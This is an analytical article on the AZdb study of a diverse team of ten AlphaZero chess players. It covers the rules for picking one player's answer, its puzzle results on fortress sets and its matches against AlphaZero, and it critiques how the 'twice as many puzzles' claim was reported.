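The ten players mostly agree on a move. With one simulation, they choose an average of 1.26 different moves per position, so all ten must pick the same move in at least 74% of the positions. With 100,000 simulations, they must all agree in at least 35%. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since a single player can choose different moves when it searches the same balanced opening twice. In eight popular openings that the researchers examined more closely, grandmasters had played every move the team chose, although a few were rare.

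The team's variety peaks at 400 simulations, the budget that the players used in training, and is lowest with a single simulation. The ratings don't fit well with one explanation, the "spinning top" hypothesis that styles vary most among players of medium strength. Sanjaya's cycles do seem to be most common among human players of medium strength, but AlphaZero's raw policy, rated 1777, is much closer to that range than the engine with 400 simulations, rated 2470. Under the hypothesis, variety should therefore be greatest with a single simulation. The rating scales aren't the same, but they would have to be very far apart to change this conclusion.

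The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. The program measures each player's average piece placement in games played with 400 simulations, so the players learn to differ at that budget and not necessarily at others. With one simulation, there is almost no search for the diversity values to influence, while at 100,000 the search has more time to find that one move is better. Training a second team with a different budget would test this explanation, because the peak should move with the budget.

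### Choosing one answer from ten

When the players disagree, the team needs a way to choose between them without knowing the answer. In what Zahavy's team calls sub-additive planning, every player first searches the position separately, which takes ten full searches instead of one. A simple rule then picks a player from the search statistics:

- The visit rule picks the player whose favourite move has the most visits.
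- The value rule picks the player whose best move has the highest average value.
- The lower-confidence-bound rule, LCB, subtracts PUCT's exploration bonus from each move's value instead of adding it, then picks the player with the highest result. This marks down moves that the search has visited little for their prior.
- The gap rule takes all players whose best value is within a certain gap of the highest and picks the lowest of them. The gap is the largest exploration bonus of any move in any player's search.

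Suppose three players each search a position with two legal moves, using 400 simulations. The table gives the figures for each player's favourite move.

| Player | Visits | Value | Bonus | Value minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 210 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The visit rule picks player 1, the value rule picks player 2, and LCB picks player 3. If the largest bonus in any of the searches is 0.15, on player 3's other move, the gap rule accepts values down to 0.25. All three players then qualify, and the rule picks player 1, which has the lowest value. With a gap of 0.01, only player 2 would qualify.

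One reason to pick the lowest value is that the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. If ten players estimated the same value with independent random errors of typical size 0.1, the highest estimate would be about 0.15 too high on average. Zahavy and colleagues report that the gap is usually small, so the rule mostly behaves like the value rule and differs from it mainly when the players are uncertain.

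None of this protects the team from a confident mistake in a fortress. Suppose the attacker is to move, nine players score the fortress at +0.9 for the attacker, and the tenth correctly scores it at 0. The value rule won't choose the tenth player, and neither will the gap rule unless the gap is very large. If the defender is to move, the nine wrong scores become −0.9 and the value rule chooses the tenth player. In Penrose's 2017 position, White is the defender and is to move, so one player that scores it as a draw could be enough. But the value rule would choose that player because its score is the highest, and would do the same if the position were lost.

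Choosing a player before the search would avoid nine of the ten searches. Zahavy's team tried this using the players' raw values, their priors and how evenly the priors were spread, but the results were no better than always using player 0. Switching between players within a single search didn't work well either. A trained selector may do better than these fixed rules. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to imitate individual grandmasters, along with a separate network that picks one of them for each move. The combination did better against Stockfish than any of the imitators alone. But those games tested ordinary play, where a selector can learn from many similar positions, and it would have far fewer to learn from in the case of fortresses.

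Oracle selection, which Zahavy's team calls max-over-latents, avoids the problem by using the known solution to choose the player. It counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it, so no selection rule can score higher. This shows whether any of the players can find the solution, but it also favors a group whose answers vary more, even if no player is stronger. Ten programs that guessed at random between a win, a draw and a loss would include at least one right answer for about 98% of positions.

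## What diversity gained on puzzles and in games

Zahavy and colleagues tested the trained team on the same five puzzle sets as AlphaZero. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, first with one million simulations per position and then with 100 million. For the selected team, a rule based on the search statistics picked one player's answer. For the oracle, a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it.

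| Set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Selected team | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 40.88 → 45.28 | 40.88 → 50.31 | 41.51 → 49.69 | 43.40 → 54.72 |
| Challenge | 28.89 → 30.00 | 15.56 → 42.22 | 17.78 → 42.22 | 40.00 → 53.33 |
| Hard Talkchess | 32.38 → 66.03 | 49.61 → 68.41 | 60.19 → 77.57 | 69.04 → 84.20 |
| Lichess | 85.53 → 93.66 | 87.26 → 96.13 | 94.34 → 97.80 | 96.07 → 98.63 |
| Strategic test | 95.95 → 96.96 | 95.30 → 96.80 | 96.13 → 97.19 | 99.14 → 99.43 |

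The budgets are per player, so a team of ten uses ten times as many simulations as AlphaZero. The captions give the full training setup, with ten players, for both budgets.

With 100 million simulations, the selected team did better than AlphaZero on every set. With one million, it did better on four sets, but on the 15-puzzle Challenge set AlphaZero solved an average of 28.89% and the team 17.78%, a difference of less than two puzzles. These averages and their spreads are consistent with AlphaZero solving four, four and five puzzles in its three runs, and the team solving two, two and four. The team's lead on this set with 100 million simulations is also only about two puzzles, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

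Player 0 solved about two Challenge puzzles at the smaller search budget and six at the larger one, while AlphaZero hardly improved. Both trained only to win, so it's hard to see why extra search would help one so much more than the other. With only 15 puzzles, chance differences between the two trained networks may explain much of the gap.

### What "twice as many" refers to

According to the paper's abstract, AZdb solves twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero. Quanta Magazine repeated this and added that the team could solve more than half of the Penrose puzzles. Both claims fit the oracle scores best. In the version that Zahavy and colleagues posted in July 2024, the oracle solves 1.8 times as many Challenge puzzles as AlphaZero with the larger budget, and the selected team solves 1.4 times as many. The oracle's lead is three or four puzzles.

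On the Penrose set, the oracle scores 54.72% and the selected team scores just under half. The paper's main text gives 56.6% for AZdb, one position more than the oracle score in the table. Player 0 alone scores above half, so reaching that level didn't require the other nine players' answers.

Readers of the Quanta article could easily overestimate the effect by a wide margin. The article reports that AlphaZero solved less than 4% of the Penrose puzzles and the diversified version over half, which suggests that the team solved about fifteen times as many. But the low figure is for the scaled-down AlphaZero with a million simulations, and the high one is for the full team with 100 million. With the same training setup and the same number of simulations per player, AlphaZero solved 45.28%, so the oracle's lead is five positions out of 53. Since many of the 53 are close variants of each other,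 those five may represent only one or two new ideas.

Zahavy and colleagues also describe AZdb as stronger than Stockfish 8 on the three hardest sets. On the Challenge set, however, only the oracle did better than Stockfish 8, which solved 46.67% with the long budget.

### Better players, more ideas, better choices

A team can beat AlphaZero because its best player is stronger, because other players find solutions that the best one misses, or because a selection rule picks out those solutions. Only the last is a benefit of having a team when nobody knows the answer. The next table shows these gains separately, in percentage points, at 100 million simulations.

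| Set | Player 0 over AlphaZero | Oracle over player 0 | Selected team over player 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | +5.0 | +4.4 | −0.6 |
| Challenge | +12.2 | +11.1 | 0.0 |
| Hard Talkchess | +2.4 | +15.8 | +9.2 |
| Lichess | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Strategic test | −0.2 | +2.6 | +0.4 |

The clearest usable gain is on Hard Talkchess, where selection raised the score from 68.41% to 77.57%, with a spread between runs of only about one point. The net gain equals 29% of the puzzles that player 0 missed, and more than half of the gain possible with the oracle.

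It captured about two thirds of the available gain on the Lichess puzzles. The effect there was larger with the smaller budget, where the score rose from 87.26% to 94.34%, or about 40 more of the 560 puzzles.

On the Penrose and Challenge sets, the two that Zahavy's team assembled to trick engines, selection gained nothing over player 0 at the larger budget. The other players found new solutions, but too few of them were selected to improve the result. At the smaller budget, selection gained about a third of a position on each set.

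This pattern makes sense if most of the Lichess and Hard Talkchess solutions win something. A player that finds a winning combination gets a higher searched value than the players that miss it, so a rule that favours high values tends to choose the right player. In a fortress, the rule helps only when the defender is to move, as in Penrose's 2017 position. In the composed position with thirteen white bishops, the rule favours the players that miss the draw, because their values are higher. The two effects may roughly cancel on the Penrose set.

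In the strategic test, an engine must find the best of several reasonable moves and gets partial credit for the others, so the values of the candidate moves are probably close together. The rule captured only about 15% of the available gain on this test.

Player 0's lead over AlphaZero is less certain than the gains from selection. Each figure comes from three test runs, without retraining. AlphaZero and player 0 were trained separately, so part of the gap between them could be due to chance. Player 0, the selected team and the oracle all use the same network, so chance in training can't explain the differences between them.

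### Fortresses that all the players misjudge

With 100 million simulations, the oracle got 29 of the 53 Penrose positions right in every run, so all ten players were wrong about the other 24. Only seven of the 53 positions aren't draws, so calling every position a draw would have got 46 right. At least 17 of the 24 missed positions must be draws that no player evaluated as close enough to equal.

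The players mostly share the same blind spot. Compared with player 0 alone, the other nine added between two and three positions. The same network evaluates positions for all ten, and the diversity reward is based on where pieces stand on average, so there was no particular reason for any player to learn about locked boards.

The team solved both of Penrose's original positions. Some of its players evaluated them correctly without having trained on them, while AlphaZero and the team's other players did not. This is the best evidence in the paper that varied experience can help with a fortress, because AlphaZero needed to start training games from such positions to solve them.

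A correct score doesn't always mean that the player understood the position, though. AZdb normally keeps its diversity terms switched on while it solves puzzles, and they affect the searched values of players 1 to 9. If the result has a weight of 0.9 and the diversity part is zero, a value of −0.55 becomes −0.495. On the scoring scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.225 and 0.2525, and only the second is within 0.25 of a draw. Unless the researchers removed the diversity terms before scoring, these terms could have earned AZdb a few points on drawn positions without any better judgement.

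### Does the team just search more?

The team's ten players run 100 million simulations each, for a total of one billion. The team might well solve more puzzles than AlphaZero does with 100 million simulations, whether or not its players differ.

To test this, Zahavy and colleagues ran player 0 on each Lichess puzzle several times with different random seeds and combined its answers the same way as the team's. They used the scaled-down version, with up to five players. The diverse team solved more puzzles than the repeated searches at every group size and search budget, whether the oracle or a usable selection rule chose the answer. Adding players brought the largest relative gain at 625 simulations, the tested budget closest to the 400 used in training.

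When they switched off the diversity terms, which make the players differ, during the test searches, the team gained less from its extra players, so the terms seem useful on these puzzles. The team also gained more when it chose moves by value, or by value minus the exploration bonus, than when it chose them by visits. A move that one player has only just discovered may have a high value long before it has the most visits.

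These experiments show that different players are more useful than repeated attempts by the same one, but repeated attempts are a fairly weak baseline. Each search uses the same priors and values, so if a low prior keeps player 0 from exploring a sacrifice, another search with the same budget probably won't explore it either. A single search with the whole team's budget would be a stronger baseline.

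The main results allow a rough comparison between the selected team and AlphaZero with ten times as much search. On the Lichess set, the team solved 94.34% with one million simulations per player, or ten million in total, slightly more than the 93.66% AlphaZero solved with 100 million. AlphaZero did better on Hard Talkchess, with 66.03% against 60.19%, and led by about four points on the Penrose set and twelve on the Challenge set.

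Player 0's longer search beat the team's shorter ones on all five sets, but it used ten times as many simulations. A fairer comparison would be a single search of ten million simulations, which the main results don't include. The team also has a practical advantage in memory use. Zahavy and colleagues stopped at 100 million simulations because larger search trees no longer fit in memory, whereas ten separate searches can run one after another, each with its own tree.

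Independently trained copies of AlphaZero can also gain from working as a group, but training them takes far more compute than training AZdb. Diversity has helped in Go as well. *Transcendence* (2024) cites earlier studies in which a diverse team beat single programs and uniform teams, even when the diverse team's programs were individually weaker.

### Matches against AlphaZero

Each member of the team also played AlphaZero from 74 openings, once with each colour. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose openings that gave one side a large advantage, up to the equivalent of 15 pawns, so that few games would be drawn. Both engines used 400 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. The researchers repeated these matches 500 times, for a total of 74,000 games per team member.

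| | Average score | Elo over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3, the weakest member | 53.08% | 21.4 |
| Player 0 | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Oracle | 58.60% | 60.3 |

All ten players were stronger than AlphaZero, even though each had only about a tenth of the usual number of training games of its own. The reward for being different weakened the nine players other than player 0 very little. Player 2 scored 54.22%, which differs from player 0's score by 0.03 points, far less than the standard error of 0.34. Zahavy and colleagues credit the more varied training games for the team's lead over AlphaZero. That is plausible, but the standard error reflects only chance in the match games, so some of the lead could again come from chance in training.

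The players also have different strengths. Player 0 does well in a line of the Benoni Defence but is weak in the Blumenfeld Gambit compared with its teammates. In one line of the French Defence, all the players perform about equally. With White, player 2 scored 69.86% and player 0 scored 68.27%. With Black, player 9 was narrowly the best.

The researchers chose a player for each game by looking at how all ten had done with the same opening and colour in the other 499 repetitions. Leaving out the game itself is important because even if ten equally strong players each had a 50% chance in every game, the best of their ten averages over 500 games would be about 53.4% by luck. The oracle presumably picks the best player after seeing all the results, so its 60.3 Elo includes some of this luck.

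The 50.3 Elo comes from the gap rule, which here takes all players within 0.004 of the best average and picks the lowest of them. The other three rules gave 40 or 41. The gap rule differs from taking the best average only when players are almost tied, so it seems unlikely to be worth another ten points. About 40 is the safer estimate, and player 0 alone provides 30 of it.

In another experiment, the researchers used 90 repetitions to choose players and tested the choices on 30 new ones. The team scored 59.8%, more than the oracle's score in the main results, so the two experiments can't be directly comparable. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for Stockfish at reduced strength. It uses 6,960 games to select Black's replies to three first moves, then tests the same replies in 5,220 new games.

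Choosing a player for a familiar opening is much easier than choosing one for a new puzzle, because the team already has hundreds of results from that opening against the same opponent. Those results are informative even if every player misjudges the position. For a new puzzle, the rule can only use the players' own values and visits. To choose players for fortresses the way it does for openings, the team would need to have played out many similar fortresses and have some way to recognise the similarity.

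The objection about extra search doesn't apply to the match result, because only the chosen player searches during a game, although building the record took 740,000 games. The matches provide hardly any information about fortresses, because only about 3% of player 0's games were drawn.

### Later work on mixed teams

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the AZdb puzzle tests with another engine. The puzzles that Feng and colleagues generated would be a useful independent test for a team like AZdb, although few are likely to be fortresses.

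The closest later experiment is *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which combines a chess engine with a network that imitates human play. In chess, a "centaur" is a human and a computer playing as a team. The study focuses on how to tell which member has the advantage over the other, the step at which AZdb gained nothing on the Challenge set. It concludes that such teams will need human intuition or automated tools to guide how far to trust each member's recommendations.

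Groups of people face a similar problem. *DeliChess* (2026) records 321 discussions of chess puzzles across 107 group sessions. Discussion improved the answers on average, and groups whose initial solutions varied more in quality tended to gain more. This may be partly because a group with one strong answer and several weak ones has more to gain by adopting the strong one. Some groups, however, abandoned a strong solution they already had.

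In rare cases, a group reached a better solution than any member had at the start. AZdb's selection rules can't do this, because they only choose among the players' finished answers.
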